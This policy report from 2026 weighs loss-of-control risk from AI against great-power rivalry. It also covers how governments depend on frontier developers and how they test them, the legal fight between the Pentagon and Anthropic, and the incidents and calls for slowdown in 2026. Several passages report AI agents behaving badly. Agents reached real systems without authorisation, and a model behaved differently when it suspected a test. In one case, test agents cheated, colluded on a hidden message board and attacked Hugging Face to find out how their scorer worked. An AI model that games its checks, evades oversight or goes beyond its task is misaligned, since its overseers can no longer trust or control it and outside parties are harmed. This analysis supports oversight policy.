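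In other words, a state should hold back if catastrophe is more than 25 times as bad as falling behind, which puts the cutoff at 250. Most people would say that human extinction easily passes that test. But the cutoff depends on how much danger racing adds. If racing adds one percentage point instead of four, the cutoff rises to 1,000, and if it adds a tenth of a point, to 10,000. The cutoff is also higher for someone who thinks second place means "game over". If they value the advantage at 50 instead of 10, and racing still adds four points, it is 1,250. Two officials can therefore agree that extinction would be the worst thing imaginable but disagree about racing, because they have different beliefs about how likely extinction is and how bad second place would be.

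The rival's beliefs matter as well. If one state puts the loss from a catastrophe at 300 and the other puts it at 100, the first paces, the second races, and the first state's expected payoff is −28. That would rise to −6 if it could persuade its rival to share its view, so it has a strong interest in sharing evidence of danger. Some people in China might be receptive. Pekingnology, a newsletter about the country, transcribed an event to which Senator Bernie Sanders had invited two Chinese experts. One of them, Zeng Yi, was inclined to agree that uncontrolled AI development threatens humanity. Bessent responded in a post, which the newsletter quotes, that "the real threat to AI safety" was letting another nation set the global standard.

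Even below the cutoff, both states gain from an agreement to pace if each can catch the other cheating. At a cost of 100, a state gains 6 by secretly breaking the agreement, so the expected penalty must be greater than 6 to deter it. AEI's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (September 2026) makes American restraint conditional on China doing the same, for much the same reason. The example leaves out a great deal, including the benefits of AI, third countries, and companies that may race whatever their governments want.

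### The case for the ranking

Michael Vermeer's team at RAND has done some of the most careful work that supports ranking loss of control below rivalry and misuse. Its study, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, appeared in May 2025, according to The Sociable, a technology news site. The study found that extinction would be very hard to bring about, but not impossible.

Much of the work was checking physical limits. The team concluded that all the world's warheads would raise less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and could not irradiate all the usable farmland. Powerful greenhouse gases were more dangerous because they last for centuries and a lethal amount would weigh less than the plastic people make each year. An AI system would still have to arrange their production without international monitors noticing. Vermeer writes in Scientific American that none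 of the scenarios could happen by accident.

If extinction requires a long and deliberate campaign, officials have several chances to stop it, often with defences they already want for other reasons. Vermeer recommends fewer nuclear weapons, limits on the worst greenhouse gases and better pandemic surveillance. An agency that watches for bioterrorism would be helping to prevent extinction by AI even if its staff doubted the risk. He rejects a halt to AI because people value its benefits highly, but he recommends safety research even to those who doubt the extinction argument. He also thinks forecasts of extinction risk, which often fall between 0 and 10% by 2100, are of little use for policy.

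The RAND study supports the ranking less strongly than it seems to. The study examined extinction, but losing control of AI could have terrible results well short of that. It also could not rule out two routes to extinction. That is a good reason to protect against pathogens and monitor chemical production, but it does not show that AI is unlikely to escape human control.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compared AI with electricity and the internet, which changed the world without becoming a rival species, in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) now call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they think the speed at which people and organisations change will limit its effects. They expect highly capable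 models to remain widely available, so they don't want to rely on aligning models or keeping them out of the wrong hands. They call resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm, the most neglected defence.

That view favours work on misuse, since people with bad intentions will have access to good models. If it is right, a sudden takeover is also less likely, because an AI system would meet the same obstacles as everyone else. Kapoor and colleagues take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. In their first tests, however, expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading AI agents produced from open-ended research. The group plans to repeat the tests as models improve, and a different result would weaken its case.

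The same argument also weakens Bessent's position, because a lead of three to six months in the best models is worth less if institutions limit how quickly AI changes anything. China's government may already think so. Panellists in the Federation of American Scientists' *January 2026 AGI Global Risk* (2026) pointed out that it puts more weight on spreading AI through existing industries, and they warned against assuming a simple race to AGI. Participants in the Belfer Center's *Debating the U.S. National AI Strategy* noted that American strategy assumes a technological lead automatically becomes a military advantage. Someone can therefore agree with Kapoor and colleagues about loss of control and still reject the policy of racing.

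Expert opinion gives some support to officials' high ranking of misuse. In a study announced by MIT Sloan (2026), researchers asked 272 specialists from 37 countries about 24 kinds of AI risk. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the specialists gave 18 of the 24 a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 under business as usual. Weapons and cyberattacks were among the five that stayed above 10% even with practical safeguards. So were dangerous capabilities in AI systems, which could help either a criminal or an escaping model. The researchers' examples of a catastrophe included a million deaths and $100 billion in losses, so a cyberattack could qualify without killing anyone.

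Older arguments for waiting are now weaker. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) urged policymakers to spend most of their time on more urgent harms because AI agents were nowhere near matching even an ordinary technician at AI research. Within a year, developers were using models to write training code and evaluate their successors. The commentary also accepted that protective measures would become necessary as general intelligence got closer, so its reasoning now supports giving loss of control more attention. Brookings scholars returned to the subject in September 2026 in *Is the AI existential threat real*, a collection on the risks and possible regulation.

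Other sceptics object to the attention extinction gets. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, is more afraid of people using AI to oppress and kill one another. The science writer Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, calls extinction a story that the AI industry has imposed on everyone else. Companies may well benefit from making their products sound powerful. They can also benefit from the warning that China will win if anyone slows them down, so suspicion of their motives is a reason to doubt both that warning and the one about extinction.

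### The case against it

*Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, from the Existential Risk Observatory, replies to RAND that an AI system that had already taken power would not need a perfect pathogen. It could make one part of the population kill another, or get a few people to build weapons under a false pretext, and it could take as long as it liked. Vermeer considered communities that sealed themselves off a major obstacle, but they would be a much smaller one if the AI had centuries to find them. The risk then depends on whether AI could take and keep control of a society in which people still run the power stations and factories, a question the RAND team did not set out to answer.

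Loss of control could be irreversible, which is a reason to act early. After a cyberattack, engineers repair the system and governments change the rules, but people might have no chance to apply what they learned from a large enough loss of control. Those who fear China can make the same argument, since a rival with a permanent military advantage might be impossible to dislodge. The two cases differ mainly if loss of control leads to extinction, because people living under a dominant foreign power could still resist or outlast it.

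Critics of racing often add that a lead is worth nothing if nobody controls the technology. In the example of the two states, suppose the 10 points of advantage count only if no catastrophe happens. A lone racer then has a 94% chance of keeping them, so their expected value is 9.4 points, and the cutoff at which pacing becomes better falls only from 250 to 235. The critics' claim therefore changes little when the odds of catastrophe are low. But if racing alone carried a 50% chance of catastrophe, the lead would lose half its expected value, even before counting other losses.

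Some researchers think the odds are at least that bad. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), in *The Problem*, expect human extinction if developers build superintelligence with anything like current methods. They argue that AI will surpass human ability, that superintelligent systems will pursue goals, and that those goals will very probably be wrong. Anyone who accepts these claims has little reason to care which country builds superintelligence first. Bessent's ranking makes sense only to people who reject at least one of the claims, or who expect safety research to solve the problem in time.

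Security officials may more readily accept an argument that doesn't mention extinction. *Off Target* (2026), a CNAS paper by Caleb Withers and two co-authors, calls the Pentagon's urgency about AI appropriate but argues that misalignment could spoil the result. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder that also supports AI safety research, helped pay for the work. The paper starts with a failure in ordinary software. In 1991 a timing error stopped a Patriot battery from intercepting a missile, and 28 American soldiers died. Engineers could trace that fault through the code, but they can't do this with a neural network because its behaviour depends on as many as trillions of numbers that nobody chose.

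A system that has learned the wrong goal can also do more harm as it becomes more capable. Withers and his co-authors give the example of a targeting system that has learned to pick the wrong targets. A more capable version would find more of them. Testing may not reveal the problem. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to reach a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a level. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and still went right, because it had learned to move in that direction rather than to find the coin.

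Hegseth has a partial answer, because his strategy relies on fielding systems early and learning from failure. This works when failures are visible and do little damage. But a model may behave better when it detects a test. In some evaluations, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed signs of suspecting a test over 80% of the time, compared with under 10% for its predecessor. When Anthropic suppressed the internal activity linked to that suspicion, the model misbehaved more. An army might learn about such a fault only in a war, when an enemy is deliberately creating conditions the designers never tried.

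Military work may also make misalignment more likely. Developers usually train models to be honest and harmless, while soldiers and spies sometimes need secrecy, deception and force. A military model would have to use these when it had permission and never otherwise. Withers and his co-authors worry most about models that are good at hacking, which could copy themselves beyond their operators' reach, and models that help to build other models, which could pass on their faults to their successors. Either failure might be impossible to reverse. Security agencies are likely to have some of the best hacking models.

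CNAS suggests several remedies that do not require a slowdown. Agencies could run exercises in which a team plays a model working against its operators, with the same access to email or code that the real model would have. Agencies could also buy models from at least two developers, so that one company's mistake does not affect every system, and use one model to check another. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation could make alignment one of its main subjects. These measures would conflict with the Pentagon's schedule if an exercise took longer than the 30 days Hegseth allows for putting a new model into service.

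### Deterrence by sabotage

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, published "Superintelligence Strategy", an attempt to turn loss of control into a problem that security officials know how to handle. They argued that no major power would let a rival gain sole command of superintelligence, because the rival could use it to dominate everyone or could lose control of it, in which case everyone might die. Other states would therefore sabotage the project, first with spying and covert cyberattacks and, if those failed, with strikes on data centres.

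Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and thought it already described relations between the great powers. They wanted governments to make the standoff more stable by agreeing on steps of escalation and building large data centres away from cities. They also opposed a crash American programme to build superintelligence, because China would see it coming and might sabotage it. Their strategy included keeping dangerous AI from terrorists and strengthening American industry, so they did not ask officials to give up rivalry or stop worrying about misuse.

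In the two-state example, effective sabotage would remove the reward for racing alone. If it stopped the project early, the chance of catastrophe would return to 2%, neither state would gain a lead, and the racer would finish at −2, no better than if it had paced. But sabotage might start a war. If a war also counted as −100, a state facing a lone racer would do better to sabotage the project than to join the race only if the chance of war was below 8%. Above that, it would race too, so its threat of sabotage would not be credible.

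Critics doubt that the comparison with nuclear weapons holds. The RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr raised objections soon after publication, and the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold later focused on what intelligence agencies can detect. A missile launch is unmistakable, but progress towards superintelligence might come from a new algorithm that would not show up in satellite images. A state might miss the decisive moment or attack a harmless project by mistake. Developers can also keep copies of a model in several places, so destroying one data centre may only delay them.

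Defenders of the idea reply that the threat of sabotage can discourage a government from spending hundreds of billions of dollars on a target, even if sabotage is not certain. They add that very large data centres are hard to hide and that spies have been getting into technology companies for years. These are fair points about a deliberate bid for dominance, but they are less relevant to accidents like those of summer 2026, when agents broke out during tests that no foreign power had any reason to attack. To prevent such accidents, a government would have to know what its own companies were training and testing.

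## How far do governments depend on the companies that build frontier AI?

The US government knows what American developers are training and testing mostly because they choose to tell it, and it needs their consent to test a model before release. Its armed forces use models that no government laboratory can match, and its officials get much of their technical advice from people who sell the technology. Other governments are in a similar position, usually with less money. But the companies need governments too, and a 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic showed how much damage a state can do to a developer that refuses its terms.

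### Access to models before release

In the United States, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is responsible for pre-deployment testing. Its predecessor, the AI Safety Institute, signed the first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, reports that CAISI has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. On 5 May 2026, CAISI's parent agency, NIST, announced similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

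CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, or about two a month if they all took place after the first agreements. Some covered advanced models that the companies had not yet released. Developers often supply versions with reduced safeguards or none, which lets testers find capabilities that the safeguards would otherwise hide. Specialists from other agencies can take part, and some tests can run on classified systems. This is an advantage over testing by the companies alone, because judging whether a model could help design a nuclear weapon may require secrets that no company holds.

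The agreements require little of the companies. NIST presents them as a way to share information and encourage "voluntary product improvements", and they give CAISI no stated power to delay a release or order a fix. Because a company can withdraw, it ultimately decides which version the testers see, when and for how long. It can also withhold its training data and the results of its own tests.

Britain's AISI also depends on the companies' consent. It too can get models without their usual protections, and Mythos 5's cyber safeguards were off when AISI tested it, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In late 2024 the British and American institutes jointly tested an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model, and both cautioned that they had limited time. In 2025 Google gave AISI access to Gemini 2.5 Pro only after releasing it to the public.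 Critics accused the company of breaking a promise, but it had not violated any British law.

Companies do not release some of their most capable models to the public. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would deploy its Mythos model for defensive cybersecurity work with selected organisations. It briefed senior officials in several agencies before anyone outside the company could use the model, and later gave government partners access. A restricted release gives defenders time to repair their software before attackers have the same tool, but it also lets a private company decide which defenders get that time. Kelley and DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House* that by June American agencies were pressing for access to Mythos, while the White House gave them no guidance on whether they could use it.

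Developers also keep models for their own use. In mid-July 2026, Anthropic's most capable model was one it used only internally, called Model 2, which it rated slightly ahead of Mythos 5 overall. Such models are a serious gap in any system that tests before release, because a developer may use a model on its own code and research months before selling it, or may never sell it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) claims that a misaligned model is more likely to cause a catastrophe through use inside the company than through outside customers. If that is right, governments have arranged their tests around release when internal use is more dangerous. CAISI's work on unreleased models narrows the gap, but only for models that a company decides to show it.

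### Learning about dangerous behaviour

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains how the company found them. All three happened during cyber tests built by an outside partner. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the real internet. Anthropic used an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts for such cases, but the search missed a batch that contained a fourth incident, from January. Staff found the batch in August while collecting transcripts for METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe.

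For seven months, not even Anthropic knew about the January incident, so a law requiring companies to report such events would have produced no report. The incident was discovered because outsiders had asked for the raw records and someone had to assemble them. Governments that want to know about early losses of control may therefore need a right to see companies' records as well as receive their reports.

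Governments occasionally give companies information about the companies' models. On 4 August AISI, a government body, disclosed that Mythos 5 had taken unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 test runs. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, which was its normal practice at the time. Anthropic then studied the transcripts and published its analysis in October alongside AISI's own. AISI could find the fault and report it to Anthropic only because Anthropic had given it access to the model.

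Anthropic's August risk report is an unusually detailed account of what a developer thinks could go wrong. Anthropic argues that its models are very unlikely to have severe, hidden misalignment that shows up across most situations. If they did, the company thinks its safeguards would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. Its low overall risk estimate therefore relies heavily on the models not being misaligned in this way. Anthropic also admitted mistakes that it had no duty to reveal. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi, describes one case in which agents ran unmonitored with access to sensitive resources.

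In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 20 October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to the safeguards or the alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk if one arose. Their estimate is much less reassuring than it first sounds, because developers are working hard to make models more capable.

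The reviewers had to rely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. They could not check its claims against the company's logs or test results, so they could judge its reasoning but not its factual accuracy. The internal version included examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, which led Jurkovic and colleagues to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An official who read only the public report would have formed too favourable a view of the monitoring.

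Anthropic also had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It did neither, and METR made only minor changes after the company commented. Still, readers have to trust that Anthropic would have let a harsher review be published.

METR obtained better terms for its next review, which covered the risk that AI takes over AI research. Anthropic shared extensive non-public data for the *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November. Anthropic kept the right to redact, but METR could tell readers whether Anthropic had used it and whether the missing material mattered. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low. It also found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold by mid-July. Anthropic writes its own thresholds and had updated the one for automated research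 since its previous report.

Outside reviewers can improve what a company publishes, even without legal powers. An earlier review by METR (2026) led to changes. In May 2026 it found that Anthropic's February argument about automated research was inadequately supported, and METR said it expected the company to revise the public version.

Outside evaluators can compare companies, which matters because Anthropic publishes more than most. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* was a pilot study of the risk that AI agents inside frontier developers start operating without permission. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. xAI did not, although it signed a testing agreement with the US government two months later. Governments therefore know least about companies that decline to take part, and those companies could have the most to hide.

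### The Pentagon and Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon's central AI office gave Anthropic, which had already passed an 18-month security vetting, a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The office made similar awards to OpenAI, Google and xAI that summer. These details come from Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026).

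Anthropic let the Pentagon do things that it forbids ordinary customers to do, including offensive cyber operations. Its terms for military work always ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, and at first ruled out some other uses that it later agreed to allow. Those limits existed only as written terms, since Anthropic cannot see what the military asks Claude to do. Once a model is running on a military system, the company also cannot alter it or shut it down. If a model in a classified network began to act against its operators, the people who had trained it would not know unless the Pentagon told them, and the Pentagon might not understand why it had happened.

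In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed to drop most of them but not the bans on autonomous warfare and mass surveillance. He argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not account for what AI could do with data about Americans.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
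|---|---|
| 9 January | Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth orders "any lawful use" terms for all Pentagon AI contracts |
| 24 February | Hegseth gives Anthropic three days to agree |
| 26 February | Amodei refuses in public |
| 27 February | President Trump tells every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth bans military contractors from any business with the company |
| 3 March | Hegseth formally designates Anthropic a supply chain risk |
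| 9 March | Anthropic goes to court in San Francisco and in Washington |
| 8 April | The appeals court in Washington declines to suspend the designation |
| 27 August | Judge Lin rules in San Francisco that the government acted unlawfully |
| 25 September | The appeals court upholds Anthropic's exclusion by two votes to one |
| Early October | News reports say the Pentagon has stopped using Claude |
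| 13 October | Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear the case |

The two courts reached opposite results partly because they applied different laws. Judge Lin considered a law that lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier when an adversary might sabotage a national security system. Congress passed it with foreign spies and saboteurs in mind. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic would sabotage anything. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, which left only its claim that it could not trust a company that criticised it in the press. Lin ruled that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and denied the company a fair process. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) called the ruling a major victory for Anthropic. But Under Secretary Emil Michael responded that the company was still designated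 a supply chain risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*.

The appeals court in Washington held, by a majority, that the Pentagon "had ample support for its conclusion" that Claude posed a risk covered by a 2018 law on the security of government purchasing, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The judges thought that weighing the dangers of a new technology was the defence secretary's job, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In April they had also been reluctant to manage how the Pentagon gets its AI during an active military conflict. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

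The case was still unresolved in late November, and the exclusion remains in effect for now. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) writes that the full court will probably rehear the case, because it has overturned similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

Each side had a reasonable argument about dependence. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that filed the only outside brief in Washington supporting the government, argued that a supplier who can withhold or put conditions on critical technology creates a risk even if it means no harm. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that the government's lawyer warned of a "very real prospect of new red lines". Commanders have good reason to worry about a weapon whose maker might object halfway through a war. Anthropic's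 lawyer answered that a buyer who distrusts a seller can stop buying. That is a strong argument against the ban on contractors, which went far beyond the Pentagon's own purchases, but it is weaker when the military has no alternative ready to use.

### Who needed whom?

In early 2026 the Pentagon depended on Anthropic. Claude had until recently been the only AI model authorised for classified settings. Michael said it was a "whoa moment" for the Pentagon's leaders to learn they might be "so dependent on a software provider without another alternative", according to Fortune (2026). A senior official told Axios in February that cutting ties was possible but would require "an orderly replacement" (*Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*, 2026). Replacing Claude was difficult partly because other companies had built on it. Jeans and Stone reported for Reuters that Palantir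 had used it for parts of Maven, a platform that gives armed forces intelligence analysis and helps them pick targets.

Replacing Claude took the Pentagon a little over seven months. It had planned to finish by the end of August but ran late because so many systems contained Claude, according to the Korean news report *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026). By September, officials were describing the first deployments of frontier models adapted for military use, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). OpenAI, Google and xAI took over much of the work. The Pentagon depends on having a frontier developer, but it can switch developers in well under a year when several sell similar models.

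Governments find it harder to replace a company that has something its rivals lack. While the government was arguing in court that Anthropic threatened national security, White House officials were discussing how to work with the company on its Mythos model. According to news reports in April, the National Security Agency was already deploying the model. On 4 March, a day after the formal designation, Michael had emailed Amodei about contract terms, writing "we are very close here". Judge Lin found such behaviour hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage.

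Anthropic could afford to lose its Pentagon contract, which was worth at most $100 million a year. Hegseth's order to contractors was far more dangerous, because thousands of companies sell to the American military. Anthropic told the appeals court that it could lose hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. A government's power over a developer thus comes largely from its influence over the developer's other customers. After the September ruling, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, which represents technology companies, objected that contractors now face more uncertainty about what counts as a supply chain risk (*D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities*, 2026).

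The dispute had little to do with extinction, and loss of control came up only indirectly, in Amodei's doubts that autonomous weapons would be reliable and in the Pentagon's complaint that Claude was a black box. But it tested what happens when a developer insists on a safety limit that its government does not want. Hegseth told Anthropic that other vendors had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break. A safety limit that only one company insists on is unlikely to last if its competitors will sell without it. Competition could also improve safety. If the Pentagon bought only from developers that let it inspect their monitoring, developers would have a strong commercial reason to agree.

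### Advice from people with something to sell

Officials need technical advice, and the people who know most about frontier models usually work for the companies that build them. In 2024 the US Department of Homeland Security put the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google's parent company on an advisory board about AI and critical infrastructure. In June 2025 the US Army made four technology executives, including some from OpenAI, Meta and Palantir, lieutenant colonels in its reserve so they could advise on new technology while keeping their jobs.

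Companies' advice also changes with their circumstances. Sam Altman of OpenAI told senators in May 2023 that an agency should license the most powerful models. Two years later he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous. He may have changed his mind for good reasons, including competition from China. But senators without experts of their own had little means of judging which advice was better.

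Security professionals surveyed by the Institute for Security and Technology worried that officials cannot tell promotion from fact. The two are often hard to separate. When a company announces that its new model is too good at hacking for general release, it is both giving a warning and advertising the model. AISI's tests of Mythos helped because they confirmed Anthropic's warning. A government without such testers would have had to take the company's word or ignore a true warning.

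Congress has begun to call independent witnesses. At a Senate hearing titled "Rogue AI" on 30 September 2026, METR's president described what evaluators had observed in incidents involving AI agents and said policymakers needed reliable facts about them (*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, Painter, 2026). METR has less to gain from any particular policy than a developer does, but much of what it knows comes from access that developers granted, so even this independent advice depends on the companies' goodwill.

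Industry influence does not always favour a single company's interests. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief in Washington supporting Anthropic, although their employers stood to gain from its exclusion. Former military leaders, civil liberties groups and four technology trade associations also filed in support, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. In September 2026, some developers made public statements about slowing down.

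### What a state can force a developer to do

Governments already have considerable power over AI companies, but legislators created most of it for other purposes. Procurement is the easiest power to use, because a ministry can write almost any lawful condition into a contract without a new statute. But these conditions bind only suppliers who want the business, and the Pentagon has so far used its buying power to remove limits on AI. To require evidence of alignment instead, it would only need to change its policy.

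Export controls give the US Commerce Department power over where advanced chips go. In January 2025 it issued a rule that would also have required a licence to export the weights of the most capable closed models, but the Trump administration abandoned it in May. Such controls can slow a rival down or keep a model out of hostile hands, but they don't help if a model escapes from a data centre in the US, because no one has exported it.

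The Defense Production Act, passed during the Korean War, is more forceful. It lets the president make companies accept defence orders and put them ahead of other work. At the February meeting Hegseth warned that he might use it to make Anthropic supply Claude without restrictions. Nobody tested in court whether the Act goes that far. A judge might well distinguish between making a factory fill an order and making a developer supply a product on terms it considers unsafe. Judge Lin pointed out that the threat contradicted the designation, since a company cannot easily be both essential to national security and a danger to it.

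President Biden had used the same Act in an October 2023 executive order that required developers to tell the government when they were training very large models and to share the results of their safety tests. This was the closest the United States has come to a general duty to disclose what frontier developers are doing. President Trump revoked the order about 15 months later, in January 2025.

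Liability applies after harm has happened. People injured by an AI system can sue under ordinary negligence and product law, and California can fine large developers up to $1 million for each violation of its 2025 frontier AI law. The prospect of paying damages encourages companies to take care, at least when they could afford to pay for the possible harm. US transport regulators value preventing one death at about $13 million. At that rate, a catastrophe that killed ten million people would cost $130 trillion, more than the world produces in a year. No developer could pay even a small part of that, and after an extinction no one would be left to sue, so the threat of a lawsuit is weakest for the worst outcomes.

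Licensing could cover those outcomes because the government decides before anything goes wrong. A regulator could refuse permission to train or deploy a model until the developer had shown that it could keep the model under control. The US government does not require such a licence for frontier models. Licensing would be the hardest of these powers to use well, since nobody yet has a reliable test for hidden misalignment. A regulator would have to choose between approving models on weak evidence and blocking them all.

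### Two ways forward, and what they cost

Critics sometimes underrate the companies' case for voluntary cooperation. Under the current agreements, companies give government testers models with the safeguards removed, sometimes before release, and the testers can adapt as the technology changes. NIST says it drafted the agreements to be flexible for that reason. A statute written in 2023 might have required tests that later models passed easily. Compulsion could also make companies less candid. Anthropic published a long list of its own mistakes in August, which it probably would not have done if its lawyers had been preparing for a hostile regulator.

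Governments pay almost nothing for this access, but the arrangement has drawbacks. Testers who need a company's goodwill may hesitate to embarrass it. Developers that cooperate are at a disadvantage, because those that skip testing can release their models sooner. A company can also withdraw access over an unrelated dispute. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was about surveillance and weapons, yet a company in Anthropic's position could have responded by withdrawing its models from CAISI's tests. Anthropic chose instead to keep working with the government on Mythos.

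Independent capacity means that a government has its own experts and computers, and a legal right to examine models and records. Money is not a serious obstacle, since AISI's £66 million a year (roughly $90 million) is less than 1% of what the Pentagon requested for autonomous systems in fiscal 2026. The legal right matters more than the budget, because even a large and skilled team cannot test a model that a company withholds. The European Union has this right on paper, as its AI Act lets the Commission demand information from developers and evaluate their models.

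American officials' biggest worry about compulsory testing is delay. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has put the US lead over China at three to six months. If testing held up each new model by a month, it would use up between a sixth and a third of that lead. The loss would probably be smaller, since testers can start work while a developer is still finishing a model, and a delay to public release need not delay military use. But someone who thinks falling behind China would be ruinous would still object to a smaller loss.

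A stronger state could also misuse its powers or make mistakes. AISI's tests exposed real organisations to an AI agent's actions. Officials declared Anthropic a danger to national security after a dispute in which the company had asked for more caution than they wanted, and one federal judge found their reasons baseless. For people who want firm oversight of frontier AI, it therefore matters who exercises it. Oversight by a defence secretary with a deadline would be easier to turn against a critic than oversight by an agency that applied published safety standards and had to defend its decisions in court.

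These two approaches can be combined, and METR's November review shows roughly how. Anthropic could protect its secrets, while METR could tell readers whether the missing parts mattered. A law could give government inspectors the same terms at every frontier developer, including those that have never invited METR in. It could also cover models that a company uses only internally, and let inspectors choose the tests so that Congress would not have to predict the next model's dangers.

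## Did the incidents and slowdown calls of 2026 change government policy?

More than 70% of the foreign policy experts in the Council on Foreign Relations' July 2026 survey named a serious AI accident as the most likely trigger for change. An accident happened that same month, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems. Over the following weeks, researchers left Anthropic in protest, and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for more caution.

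Governments reacted but created few new obligations. The White House obtained a voluntary pledge from AI companies, and members of Congress questioned witnesses and drafted bills. The responses with legal force came from California, which sued OpenAI, and the European Union, whose regulators were preparing investigations. Both relied on laws that predated the accident.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who acted |
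|---|---|---|
| 11 July | OpenAI's agents begin an attack on Hugging Face | Nobody ordered it |
| 28 July | Staff of leading AI companies ask Washington for tools to slow AI down | Company employees |
| 26 August | METR publishes its investigation of the attack | Non-profit evaluator |
| Early September | Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic | Company employee |
| 12 September | Dario Amodei calls for slower development, and Sam Altman matches one of his commitments | Companies |
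| September | Companies sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence | White House and companies |
| 30 September | Senators hold a hearing on "Rogue AI" | Legislature |
| October | MI5 announces its AI Threat Assessment Centre | Security service |
| 16 November | California sues OpenAI | State government |
| 30 November | Anthropic announces a 14-day wait before new models help build their successors | Company |
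| 4 December | News emerges that the European Commission plans formal investigations | Regulator |

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on a cybersecurity test that was supposed to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and roughly 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. These figures come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two METR employees and a Redwood Research researcher, who together spent six days at OpenAI's offices.

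Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of faults in the test, and they looked for ways to cheat. They soon worked out how to produce the right answers, but their reasoning shows that they expected the automated scorer to check how they had got them. Hundreds of them attacked an outside company to get round this check, and METR concluded that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never built such a check. The agents also recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned task.

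OpenAI said that its system had gone to "extreme lengths to achieve a rather narrow testing goal". Some researchers thought the word "rogue" made the software sound too human, since people had set the goal. No hostile state or criminal was behind the attack, so it did not fit well into threat assessments that are organised by type of enemy. At least one of the models involved was for OpenAI's internal use, so a rule that applied only when a company released a model might not have covered it.

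OpenAI chose which dates METR could examine, which excluded earlier incidents during training and a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure. The company could also redact non-public information, though METR reported no important redactions beyond those it described. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. It had to rely heavily on AI agents to read the enormous transcripts, and it said the agents were often unreliable. METR also admitted that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators had influenced some decisions about drafting and redaction, though it stood by its conclusions. A government investigator with legal powers would have had less reason to worry about future invitations.

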